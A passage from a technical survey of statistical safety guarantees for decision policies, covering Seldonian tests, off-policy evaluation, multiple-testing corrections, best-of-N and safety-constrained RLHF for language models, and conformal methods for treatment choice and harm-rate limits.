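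3. Compute a confidence bound for the candidate on the second part. If the bound meets the requirement, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

The search can consider thousands of policies without weakening the guarantee, because only one of them is evaluated on the test data. But with few records, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on the first part of the data and then fails the test. Theocharous and colleagues counter this by restricting the search to mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the old policy takes an action with probability 0.4, an even mixture takes it with probability between 0.2 and 0.7. This lowers the action's largest possible weight from 2.5 to 1.75, which also makes the test easier to pass.

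The probability 1−δ applies to the whole procedure, not to the policies that pass its test. Suppose δ = 0.05 and every candidate the search can find is slightly worse than the old policy. The test will pass one at most 5% of the time, as guaranteed, but every policy it does pass will be worse than the old one. The guarantee also counts "No Solution Found" as safe, which is right only if the old policy is acceptable.

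Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, using a detailed metabolic simulator. A policy set the dose before a meal, each run was one day, and g measured how much the new policy increased dangerously low blood sugar compared with the old one. They searched over probability distributions from which to draw a dosing policy, so that each day needed only one weight instead of a product of weights.

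Over 200 trials, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm whose objective penalized low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. Zero failures in 200 independent trials implies a failure rate below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Trials in which the algorithm kept the old policy also count as successes, though, and all the patients were simulated.

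This experiment used an approximate test. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms with such tests quasi-Seldonian, and use them because they need much less data than exact ones. In a simpler example, the task was to fit a line predicting job applicants' performance while keeping the difference in average error between two groups below 0.1. The exact version needed about 500,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time. The approximate version needed about 1,500, and still violated the 0.1 limit less often than the permitted 5% of the time.

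Theocharous and colleagues ran the procedure repeatedly in a marketing simulator trained on records from the website of a Fortune 50 company. The policy chose between two classes of ads for each visitor, up to 20 times, and each new policy had to do at least as well as the initial one, with δ = 0.05. The concentration inequality needed the most data, while the bootstrap could certify an improvement after as few as 50 visitors. The bootstrap result is hard to trust because a coin-flip policy in this simulator earned a click on only 0.38% of ads. At about that rate, 50 visitors produce four clicks, which gives the bootstrap little to resample.

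Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. Each round may approve a bad policy with probability δ, so the chance of at least one mistake in k rounds can be as high as kδ. With δ at 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. The version in the marketing experiment also reused old test data in later rounds. Earlier results on that data had influenced which policies were tested, so even the per-round guarantee was no longer exact. Theocharous and colleagues judged this error small compared with the benefit of a growing test set.

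All these bounds assume that future cases resemble the recorded ones. On the website of a hotel and entertainment company, the estimated click rate of a new policy fell from about 10% to nearly zero within several days and then recovered. Forecasting the next value from the recent trend, instead of averaging all past data, cut the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025. But Theocharous and colleagues conclude that high-confidence forecasts of this kind are infeasible without further assumptions about how the world changes.

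### From the mean to the whole distribution

The bounds so far concern only the mean return. To bound the tail, Thomas and colleagues suggest redefining the reward so that a run scores −1 if the undesirable event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The mean score is then minus the probability of the event, so a bound on the mean gives a bound on the probability, which is what a chance constraint requires.

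Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply this idea to every threshold at once. Let Rᵢ be the return of recorded run i and wᵢ its weight. For any threshold t, they estimate the probability that the new policy's return is at or below t by

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × 1[Rᵢ ≤ t],

where 1[Rᵢ ≤ t] equals 1 if the return is at or below t and 0 otherwise. This estimate is right on average for every t. Because of the weights, it rises in steps of unequal height and can end above 1, so the standard confidence bands for distribution curves don't apply.

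Chandak and colleagues build their own confidence band for the distribution curve. They choose a few thresholds, called key points, and compute upper and lower confidence bounds on the cumulative probability at each. The failure probabilities allowed at the key points add up to δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1−δ. The curve never falls as the threshold increases, so an upper bound at one key point also applies to every smaller threshold, and a lower bound to every larger one. This fills in the band between the key points.

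Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100 and that the upper bounds on the probability of a return at or below 20, 40 and 60 are 2%, 4% and 12%. A return at or below 40 then has probability at most 4%, so the 5% quantile must be above 40. Going from a permitted probability to a threshold in this way is called inverting the band. The band also bounds CVaR. In the worst distribution it allows, 2% of returns are at 0, another 2% are at 20, and the next 1% are at 40, so the average over the worst 5% is at least 16.

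All such statements are true whenever the real curve lies inside the band, so an analyst can look at the 1%, 5% and 10% quantiles and decide afterwards which to report. Someone who cares about only one threshold does better to use all of δ for it.

The price in data is high. Even without weights, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 points to a failure probability estimated from 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05, so it can certify a 5% limit only if about 1% of the runs failed. If weights can reach 4, it adds 15 points, and reducing that to 3 points takes about 27,000 runs. Chandak and colleagues use a tighter inequality for weighted data, but they note that the variance of their estimates still grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their bootstrap version gives much narrower bounds without the guarantee. (Even an exact quantile bound describes the population of runs. Conformal methods address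 the outcome of a single new case.)

### Choosing the best of many

A 95% lower bound on a policy's performance is valid if the policy was fixed in advance, but not if it was chosen for having the best bound among 100 candidates tested on the same data. Theocharous and colleagues note that testing even two policies on the same data can double the error rate to 2δ. If all 100 policies fall just short of the requirement and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Choosing the best result also favors policies whose estimates are too high by chance. If the 100 policies are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, while the bound subtracts only 1.65.

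Sample splitting solves this but leaves fewer records for the test. Using half the records for the search makes the test's margin about 41% wider, and if real differences are small compared with the noise, the policy that does best on one half often fails on the other.

Another solution is to make all the bounds valid simultaneously, so the bound holds for whichever policy wins. The Bonferroni correction gives each of 100 policies an error allowance of δ/100, which raises the amount subtracted from each estimate from 1.65 to 3.29 standard errors. This is more than necessary when the policies are similar, because their estimates then tend to err together.

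Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) account for these correlations in *Policy Learning with Confidence*. They subtract k standard errors from each estimate to get a lower bound, then pick the policy with the highest bound and report that bound. For δ = 5%, k is the 95% quantile of the largest standardized error across the whole menu. It is about 3.28 for 100 independent estimates and close to 1.65 if they are almost perfectly correlated.

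The rule may reject the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose one policy has an estimated return of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.5, another has 1.8 with a standard error of 0.1, and the two estimates are independent. With two policies, k is 1.95, so the lower bounds are about 1.02 and 1.60, and the rule picks the second. Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to 14 US social programs, using published estimates of the benefit from each dollar of net government spending. Choosing by the highest estimate would put the whole budget for an age group into one program. The rule spreads the money because the benefit of a mixture is estimated more precisely. The guarantee is for average welfare and holds approximately when the estimation errors are jointly close to normal.

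*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole data set both to select policies and to compute their final bounds. During selection, it adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the cutoff that the bound must clear. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's record. With enough noise, changing a single record changes the probability of any selection by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is small. Because the selection depends so little on any one record, it can't overfit the data much, and a modest correction is enough. With the settings in the paper's experiment, the method computes the final bounds at an error level of about 8% to guarantee an error level of 10%.

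The experiment used data from a randomized trial at a technology company that was deciding which users should receive text messages. Each of the 2,949 candidate policies was acceptable only if it improved user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%. The noisy step passes at most ten policies to the final test. With simple normal bounds and a Bonferroni correction over both outcomes, testing ten policies requires subtracting about 2.6 standard errors, compared with 4.1 for the full list.

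Cho and colleagues report that their method found an acceptable policy up to four times as often as data splitting or a Bonferroni correction over the full list. It never approved an unacceptable policy in 300 simulations for each setting. But they drew the simulated data sets from about 13,000 of the trial's roughly 1.2 million records, and had used most of the rest to construct the candidate policies. So the method avoided splitting the 13,000 records, but the experiment still depended on a much larger split beforehand.

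### Language models

A language model is also a policy, with a prompt as the case and a response as the action. Companies that can query a model but not change it often use best-of-N sampling. They request N responses to each prompt and keep the one a separate scoring model rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose N from logs that contain one response and one observed reward per prompt.

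The model's provider doesn't reveal the probability of a response, so the usual weight is unavailable, but the rank of the response's score is enough to weight it. If a response outscores a fraction F of fresh responses to the same prompt, and exact repeats are negligible, its weight is N × Fᴺ⁻¹. This weight never exceeds N, but for N = 256 nearly all the total weight falls on responses with scores in the top few percent. In synthetic tests, a 95% interval for the average reward was almost nine times as wide at N = 256 as at N = 8.

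Schweisthal and colleagues compute simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1 and choose the N with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, they keep N = 1. This caution is useful because the score is an imperfect measure of accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the selected responses' scores kept rising with N while their accuracy peaked and then fell. In the test where this mattered most, their rule chose a harmful N less often than picking the N with the highest estimated accuracy did. The rule's guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

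*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian test to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, also trains a cost model on judgments about which response is more harmful. The cost model assigns each response a numerical cost, and Safe RLHF tries to keep the average cost at or below zero.

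Chittepu and colleagues add a safety margin to this limit during training, then test the finished model on held-out prompts. The model answers each prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. They return the model only if the bound is within the limit. They don't need importance weights, because a developer can run the new model on test prompts without exposing anyone to its answers.

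They tested the method on three small open models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with 1,000 prompts and δ = 10%, it never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence, but these trials resampled the same data. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment can't show whether the test would reject a model that exceeds the limit. In single runs at each of five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, the new method met every limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

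Both experiments used the learned cost model to measure harm. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with the rest tied. If the methods were equally harmful, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. GPT-4 also rated the new method's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

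The theorem bounds only the average cost, so a model can meet the limit and still give harmful answers. A model whose answers cost −10 on 90% of prompts and +20 on the other 10% has an average cost of −7, which is below a limit of zero. The same test could bound the share of harmful answers instead. If 40 of 4,000 held-back prompts produced an answer with positive cost, the 95% upper bound on that share would be about 1.3%. Both bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and harmful prompts may become more common.

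The meaning of zero cost is also uncertain. The cost model is trained on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, using an objective that depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could make a passing model fail. Chittepu and colleagues left out the extra training terms that Safe RLHF uses to push costs up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones. Their test can control sampling error in the average cost, but an average below zero doesn't necessarily mean that the amount of harm is acceptable.

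## Choosing treatments by a bound on bad outcomes

The bounds in the previous section describe a policy's results over many cases, but a doctor treating one patient may care more about avoiding a bad result than about the average. Medical statisticians have worked on this in two ways. Some look for the treatment rule with the best low quantile of outcomes over a population. Others compute, for each patient and treatment, a bound on the outcome that holds with probability at least 1−α.

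### The quantile of a population

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) developed the population version in *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes*. ("Treatment regime" is the medical term for a policy.) They seek the rule d that maximizes the α-quantile of Y(d), the outcome of a random patient under d, where larger values are better.

Fixing a target value q makes the problem easier. To get as many patients as possible above q, a rule should give each patient the treatment more likely to produce an outcome above q. The best achievable quantile is then the largest q that at least a fraction 1−α of patients can exceed. Linn, Laber and Stefanski (2018), in *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles*, prove that such rules come arbitrarily close to the best possible quantile, even when doctors make two treatment decisions in sequence.

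Xia, Zhang and Kong (2025), in *A sequential classification learning for estimating quantile optimal treatment regimes*, find q by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the outcome is a count of immune cells between 200 and 400, and the aim is the best 25% quantile, so 75% of patients must exceed the target. The search starts at 300. If only 70% of patients exceed 300 under the best rule for that target, the search moves down to 250. If 85% then exceed 250 under the best rule for the new target, it moves up to 275, and so on. At each target, the method solves a classification problem that sorts patients by which treatment suits them better, and it weights mistakes more heavily when the difference between treatments is larger.

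Wang and colleagues search directly over the coefficients of a linear rule, but this search can stop at a local optimum. In one simulation by Xia and colleagues, it missed the best rule 61.5% of the time. Xia and colleagues also compared methods on two treatments from an HIV trial of 2,139 patients, repeatedly learning a rule on half the data and testing it on the other half. The average 25% quantile of the immune cell count was 285 with Xia's method, 276 with Wang's and 284 with Linn's, with a standard deviation of about 12 across splits.

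These methods don't provide a bound that holds for a given sample size. Xia and colleagues prove that the quantile under their estimated rule approaches the best possible one, but even in favorable cases the error shrinks only at about n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many patients. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) extends the approach to more than two treatments and adds limits on side effects. By default, the expected burden of each side effect must be 15% lower than under the recorded treatments. This limit also applies to the population as a whole.

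Xia and colleagues argue that maximizing a low quantile is fairer than maximizing the mean, because it helps people who would otherwise do poorly. Whether it helps them depends on which quantile is maximized. Suppose that 20% of patients are severely ill and will live one year on drug A or two years on drug B, while everyone else will live at least five years on either. The 25% quantile is then at least five years whichever drug the severely ill receive, so a rule that gives all of them drug A can still maximize that quantile.

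### A limit for the next patient

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on past cases to compute a limit for the next case. Suppose a model predicts the loss from a treatment, where loss is reward with its sign reversed. Another 99 patients, whose data were not used to fit the model, have received the treatment. Each patient's score is the actual loss minus the predicted loss. If the next patient is exchangeable with these 99 and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 scores. With probability 95% it is among the lowest 95, which means it is below the 95th lowest past score. Adding that past score to the new patient's predicted loss gives a limit that the actual loss exceeds with probability 5%.

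With n past scores, the limit uses the score ranked (1−α)(n+1), rounded up. If this rank is greater than n, there is no finite limit, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 past cases. The limit is valid even if the model is poor, but the model's large errors raise it.

The 95% is a probability over both the past sample and the new patient, so a single number replaces the separate α and δ of earlier sections. With 99 past cases, the limit's failure rate varies from sample to sample around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 95% is also an average over patients, so the limit may fail more often for some groups than for others.

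The rank argument breaks down if new patients differ from recorded ones, for example because they are older. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) extended it to covariate shift. Let w(x) be the density of characteristics x among new patients divided by their density among recorded patients. If someone shuffled the 100 cases and hid which one was new, the chance that it was any particular case would be proportional to that case's weight. Case i therefore gets the share

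w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)]

instead of 1/100. The weighted limit uses the lowest past score at which the shares of all past cases with that score or a lower one add up to at least 1−α. The new patient's own share doesn't count towards this total, because the new score is unknown. If that share is greater than α, there is no finite limit.

An analyst usually has to estimate the weights. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a closely related method, errors in the weights lower the probability of a correct prediction by at most half their average absolute size. An average error of 0.1 could therefore raise a 5% failure rate to 10%.

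### One limit for each treatment

*Learning Robust Decision Policies from Observational Data* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2020) uses weighted conformal prediction to choose treatments. Each record contains a patient's characteristics x, the treatment a and the resulting cost. Doctors chose which patients received each treatment, so those patients aren't typical of all patients, and the weights correct for this difference. As before, b(a|x) is the probability that the behaviour policy, here the doctors' past practice, gives treatment a to a patient with characteristics x.

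1. For each treatment a, take the records of patients who received it and weight each by 1/b(a|x).
2. Use weighted conformal prediction to compute a limit L(a,x) that the new patient's cost under a stays within with probability at least 1−α.
3. Choose the treatment with the lowest limit, and report that limit to the patient.

Osama and colleagues try every possible cost for the new patient instead of setting records aside for calibration. They add each candidate cost to the data and keep it if its distance from the prediction is not unusually large compared with the distances for past patients. The limit is the highest cost they keep.

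Their first test simulated 200 patients, with α = 20% and the change in blood pressure as the cost. Untreated patients did one point better on average than treated ones, so a policy that minimizes the average cost treats nobody. But untreated patients' outcomes had a standard deviation of 20, compared with 0.2 for treated patients. For a 45-year-old, the average change was 0 with treatment and −1 without it, while the limit that the change stayed below with 80% probability was about 0.2 with treatment and 15.8 without. The lowest-limit policy treated all the women, and the men aged about 41 to 54, which raised the average cost a little and greatly reduced the risk of a large increase in blood pressure.

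It left the younger men untreated because of a lack of overlap. Past doctors had treated at most 20% of men at any age, and almost none of the younger ones. The new patient's weight is 1/b(a|x), which grows as b(a|x) approaches zero. The recorded patients' weights add up to about 200, so with α = 20% the new patient's share of the total weight exceeds α once b(a|x) is below about 2%. The limit then rises to 30, the largest change considered possible. With α = 5%, this happens once b(a|x) is below about 9.5%.

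A limit of 30 is correct but uninformative. It leads the policy to avoid treatments that have not been tried on similar patients, which is usually sensible but harmed the younger men here. Treatment would have worked as reliably for them as for anyone else, lowering their true 80% level by almost 16 points. The policy instead gave them the riskier but better documented option.

The method also makes little use of the patient's characteristics. In the version Osama and colleagues tested, the predicted cost is a weighted average over everyone who received the treatment, and the weights don't depend on how similar those people are to the new patient. The new patient's characteristics affect the limit only through b(a|x). Two people who were equally likely to receive a treatment therefore get the same limit for it, even if one is much sicker. In the simulation, the average change in blood pressure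 rises by one point with each year of age, but the limits don't reflect this increase. Any other predictor, including one that uses age, could replace the average, but this would take more computation.

The second test used the characteristics of infants from a study of special care for premature and underweight babies, with 600 cases for training and 147 for testing. Osama and colleagues simulated the outcomes because each real record gives a child's result either with the care or without it, but not both. The cost exceeded the reported limit 18.6% of the time, against a target of 20%. When they made outcomes more variable with special care than without it, their policy assigned the care less often and avoided the heavy tail of costs that a policy based on averages produced.

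All these methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail but didn't record frailty, weighting by recorded characteristics can't correct for that difference. The limit also doesn't compare treatments for the same person, so a patient whose outcome stays within the limit might still have done better with no treatment.

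### What choosing the lowest limit does

Osama and colleagues prove that each limit is valid for a treatment fixed in advance. They also state, without a separate argument, that the limit for the chosen treatment fails with probability at most α. But picking the treatment with the lowest limit favors limits that are too low, as it does when choosing among many policies.

Suppose every patient's cost would be 5 on either of two drugs. A model predicts this correctly, except that it predicts a cost of 0 on drug A for one group of 19% of patients and a cost of 0 on drug B for a different 19%. For each drug, 81% of the scores are 0 and the rest are 5, so with plenty of data and α = 20%, the conformal correction is 0 and each limit equals the prediction. Each drug's limit holds for 81% of patients, which meets the 80% guarantee. But the lowest-limit policy gives drug A to the first group and drug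 B to the second, so the limit for the chosen drug fails for 38% of patients.

As with chance constraints set separately, the failure probabilities of K limits can add up, so the general bound on the chosen limit's failure probability is Kα. For two treatments at α = 20%, this guarantees only that the chosen limit fails at most 40% of the time, and the failure rate in the example is nearly that high.

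Random error can also cause the problem. Suppose two drugs have identical effects, four patients have tried each, and the analyst ignores patient characteristics. At α = 20%, each drug's limit is the highest of its four recorded costs. A new patient's cost exceeds any one limit with probability 1/5 and exceeds both with probability 1/9. It therefore exceeds the lower limit with probability 1/5 + 1/5 − 1/9, or about 29%. With 100 patients per drug, this falls to about 22%. More data would not help in the previous example, where the model is systematically wrong.

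The problem does not appear in the measured rate of 18.6%, and the blood-pressure simulation also came close to its target. But both tests had only two treatments, and in the blood-pressure simulation one was far more predictable than the other. When one treatment has a much lower limit for nearly everyone with enough data, errors in the limits rarely change which treatment is chosen. A test with ten similar drugs would be more demanding.

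A simple fix is the Bonferroni correction, which computes each limit at level α/K. This raises the limits and makes them uninformative more often. With two treatments, α = 20% and 200 records, the cutoff for b(a|x) below which a limit is uninformative rises from about 2% to about 4.5%.

### A policy fixed in advance

Another fix is to choose the policy on one part of the records and calibrate its limits on the rest, as in the split-sample tests of the previous section. In the example with two drugs, 38% of patients have a score of 5 under the chosen policy, so calibrating for that policy adds 5 to every prediction, which makes the limits valid.

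The method of Taufiq and colleagues does this second step. It weights each record by the probability of its outcome under the new policy, given the patient's characteristics, divided by the same probability under the old policy. Both probabilities average over the actions each policy might take, so the method also works for randomized policies and continuous doses. The new case's weight depends on its unknown outcome, so the method tests a grid of possible outcomes and keeps those that pass.

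The methods were compared in a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration cases. The target was an interval containing the outcome 90% of the time. The table shows the results for the largest policy change.

| Method | Outcomes covered | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, weighted for the new policy | 91% | 10.0 |
| Conformal, ignoring the change of policy | 85% | 9.0 |
| Simulating outcomes from a fitted model | 87% | 8.3 |
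| Weighted quantiles, same interval for everyone | 94% | 43.1 |

The fitted model's intervals were too short because errors in the model affected them directly, whereas the conformal method used the same model only to estimate the weights. In a second test, on website recommendations, ignoring the change of policy had the opposite effect: the prediction sets were too large, covering up to 96% of outcomes. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst who ignores the change can't assume that the sets will cover enough outcomes.

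The method still needs overlap, and Taufiq and colleagues report that its results can suffer without it. They see its purpose as different from that of the lowest-limit rule, because it evaluates a given policy rather than choosing actions.

### Predicting the diagnosis

The problem of choosing among limits does not arise when the uncertain quantity is the same for every action. For example, when a doctor is unsure of the diagnosis, the disease the patient has does not depend on the doctor's decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) develops a method called Risk-Averse Calibration for such problems.

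The method requires a table of utilities u(a,y), which gives the value of action a when the true label (here, the diagnosis) is y. Kiyani and colleagues use this one for chest X-rays.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

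The aim is to find an action a(x) for each patient and a number ν(x), called a utility certificate, such that

Pr( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1−α.

Among all the pairs that satisfy this, the best has the highest average certificate.

A conformal prediction set C(x) is a list of diagnoses that includes the true one with probability at least 1−α. The max-min rule chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility over the diagnoses in the set, and certifies that utility. If the set contains only "normal", the rule chooses no action and certifies a utility of 10. If it contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst-case utilities are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 3 for quarantine and 7 for more tests, so the rule chooses more tests and certifies 7. If it contains all four conditions, the rule still chooses more tests but certifies only 4.

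The guarantee holds for whichever action the rule selects. Whenever the true diagnosis is in the set, every action yields at least its lowest utility over the set, so the lower bounds hold for all actions at once. They can fail only if the set excludes the true diagnosis, which happens with probability at most α, and comparing actions after the set is built doesn't change that probability.

Using prediction sets also doesn't reduce the best value that can be certified. Take any policy and certificate that meet the requirement, and let C(x) be the set of diagnoses for which the policy's action yields at least ν(x). This set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the action yields at least ν(x), which happens with probability at least 1−α. The max-min rule applied to this set certifies at least ν(x), because the original action already yields that much for every diagnosis in the set. Kiyani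 and colleagues conclude that the best policy and certificate can always be found by designing the right prediction sets.

### Spending the permitted risk

The best sets give some patients more protection than others. Suppose one patient has a 93% chance of being normal and a 7% chance of COVID-19, and another has a 60% chance of being normal and a 40% chance of COVID-19. For either patient, the set {normal} certifies 10 and the set {normal, COVID-19} certifies 4. Including COVID-19 lowers the certified value by 6 points for both patients, but it adds 7 percentage points of coverage for the first and 40 for the second.

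Kiyani and colleagues prove that all these trade-offs can be made using a single number β, the weight given to coverage. Each patient gets the set with the highest value of certificate + β × coverage. At β = 50, the first patient's smaller set scores 10 + 50 × 0.93 = 56.5 and the larger set scores 4 + 50 × 1 = 54, so this patient gets the smaller set. The second patient's smaller set scores 10 + 50 × 0.6 = 40 and the larger set again scores 54, so this patient gets the larger set. If the two types of patient are equally common, the average coverage is 96.5% and the average certificate is 7. Requiring 96.5% coverage for each patient separately would lower the average certificate to 4.

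This way of allocating risk has disturbing results when α is large. At α = 23.5%, the best solution for the same two patients is to take no action for either and certify 10 for both, even though one has a 40% chance of having COVID-19.

In practice, a trained model supplies the probabilities, and conformal calibration chooses β. For each possible diagnosis of the new patient, the algorithm adds the patient with that diagnosis to the n calibration cases, then finds the smallest β at which the sets cover at least a fraction 1−α of the n + 1 cases. It keeps the diagnosis if the patient's set at that β contains it. For the true diagnosis, all n + 1 cases are treated the same way in choosing β, so the new patient is uncovered with probability at most α. If the model is poor, the certificates are lower but still valid.

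Kiyani and colleagues tested Risk-Averse Calibration on a public collection of chest X-rays, using 70% of the images to train a neural network, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. At every α, the method's average certificate was higher than those from three standard ways of building conformal sets. A policy that maximizes expected utility according to the calibrated network had the highest average utility but took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. With α = 2%, Risk-Averse Calibration took no action in fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower.

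The utility table explains much of the difference. If a patient either is normal or has COVID-19, taking no action has a higher expected utility than more testing whenever the chance of COVID-19 is below 43%. The max-min rule recommends no action only if COVID-19 is not in the set.

In a second experiment, on film recommendations, the utility of recommending a film was the user's rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it was 0. Compared with the expected-utility policy, the method with α = 5% made 75% fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

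The guarantee covers all patients together, so it does not ensure the measured fall in missed COVID-19 cases. If 10% of patients had COVID-19, the certificate could fail for 20% of those with the disease under a limit of α = 2%. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each diagnosis, patient group and action to future work.

The method also assumes that the utility table is right. The table gives antibiotics a value of 10 for every patient with pneumonia, so a pneumonia patient who reacts badly to them still counts as a success. The certificate covers uncertainty about the diagnosis but not about how well the treatment works.

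Uncertainty about the treatment is harder to handle this way because the label would have to list the patient's outcomes under every treatment. Records show only one outcome per patient, so an analyst can't calibrate a set for the whole list directly. But separate limits for the K treatments, each at level α/K, form such a set because all K outcomes stay within their limits with probability at least 1−α. The max-min rule for this set is to choose the treatment with the lowest limit, which is the repaired version of Osama's method. Diagnosis requires neither the division by K nor overlap between treatments, if the calibration records include the true diagnosis for a representative group of patients. If doctors confirmed the diagnosis only in patients they suspected were ill, the calibration cases would again need reweighting.

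## Limiting how many people a decision rule harms

A policy that improves the average outcome can still leave many people worse off than they would be without treatment. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average effect is positive, so a policy that maximizes the average outcome treats everyone in the group. That policy would also pass a test for improvement in mean return.

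Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The harm rate of a policy is the probability that it treats someone who would have done better untreated:

P( the policy treats, and Y(1) < Y(0) ).

A limit on the harm rate is a chance constraint whose bad event is defined by comparing two outcomes for the same person. The rate is a share of the whole population, including people the policy leaves untreated, so a policy that treats only 5% of people can harm half of those it treats and still meet a 2.5% limit.

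### What a trial can show about harm

Nobody can observe this event directly, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. A large randomized trial measures the recovery rates with and without treatment, but it doesn't show whether the same people would recover in both cases.

Suppose 40% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover with it. A trial would find these rates if the treatment cured 60% of patients and harmed the other 40%, as in the opening example. It would also find them if 40% recovered either way, 20% recovered only with treatment, and 40% never recovered, so that the treatment harmed nobody. No amount of trial data can distinguish the two cases. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that the harm rate can be determined only in degenerate cases, such as when everyone with the same recorded characteristics has the same outcome without treatment.

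The recovery rates do set bounds. Let s₀ be the recovery rate without treatment and s₁ the rate with it. Everyone harmed would recover untreated, so at most s₀ of patients are harmed. Everyone harmed would also fail to recover if treated, so the share is at most 1−s₁. If treatment lowers the recovery rate, it must harm at least enough people to account for the fall. The harm rate from treating everyone therefore satisfies

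max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

With rates of 40% and 60%, the share of people harmed can be anywhere between 0 and 40%. These bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is consistent with the data.

Information about patients can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients are older and half are younger, with these recovery rates.

| Patients | Untreated | Treated | Average gain | Most that treatment could harm |
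|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 10% |
| Younger | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 20% |
| All, ignoring age | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 40% |

Averaging the bounds for the two age groups lowers the upper limit for the whole population from 40% to 15%. Kallus also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes like this one, a limit on the harm rate limits the CVaR of the treatment effect. If at most 15% of patients are harmed, the average change in recovery among the worst-affected 20% is at least −0.75.

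The lower bound on the harm rate is zero for both age groups because both gain on average. It is also zero for any policy that treats only groups with an average gain, so we can never prove from a trial that such a policy harms anyone. In practice, a limit on the harm rate restricts harm that the data can't rule out.

### Treatment as the rejection of a hypothesis

Conformal Policy Learning, Jin and Egami's method, tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm the next patient. It assigns treatment only if it rejects this hypothesis, which happens when a p-value is at most α. The method handles one treatment and a control, with a binary outcome (good or bad).

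The records don't show whom treatment harms, so the method flags everyone who might be harmed. It flags treated people who had bad outcomes and untreated people who had good ones. Anyone whom treatment would harm has a bad outcome if treated and a good one if not, so the method flags them in either arm of the trial. The method also flags many people whom treatment would not harm, which makes it cautious.

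The procedure has four steps.

1. Use one part of the trial data to fit models of the outcome with and without treatment. Rank people by their estimated average gain divided by the estimated upper bound on their probability of harm.
2. Set aside other records for calibration, and flag the people in them who might have been harmed.
3. Count the flagged people who rank at least as high as the new patient. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of calibration records plus 1. The result is the p-value.
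4. Treat the patient if the p-value is at most α and the estimated gain is positive.

With 399 calibration records and α = 2.5%, the method can treat a new patient if at most nine flagged people rank at least as high as the patient. If we could identify everyone whom treatment would harm, we could line up all 400 people, including the new patient, with the harmed ones first, in order of rank, and everyone else behind them. In a randomized trial, the new patient is equally likely to be in any of the 400 places, as in other conformal methods, and so has a 2.5% chance of being among the first ten. If the method treats a patient who would be harmed, at most nine flagged people, and therefore at most nine harmed people, rank at least as high. That patient must be among the first ten, so the probability that the new patient is treated and would be harmed is at most 2.5%.

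But flagging too many people can make the method useless. In the example with two age groups, 60% of treated older patients have a bad outcome and get a flag, although treatment can harm at most 10% of them. Among untreated older patients, only the 10% who recovered get a flag. For younger patients, the treated arm is more informative because only 20% of treated patients get a flag, compared with 70% of untreated patients.

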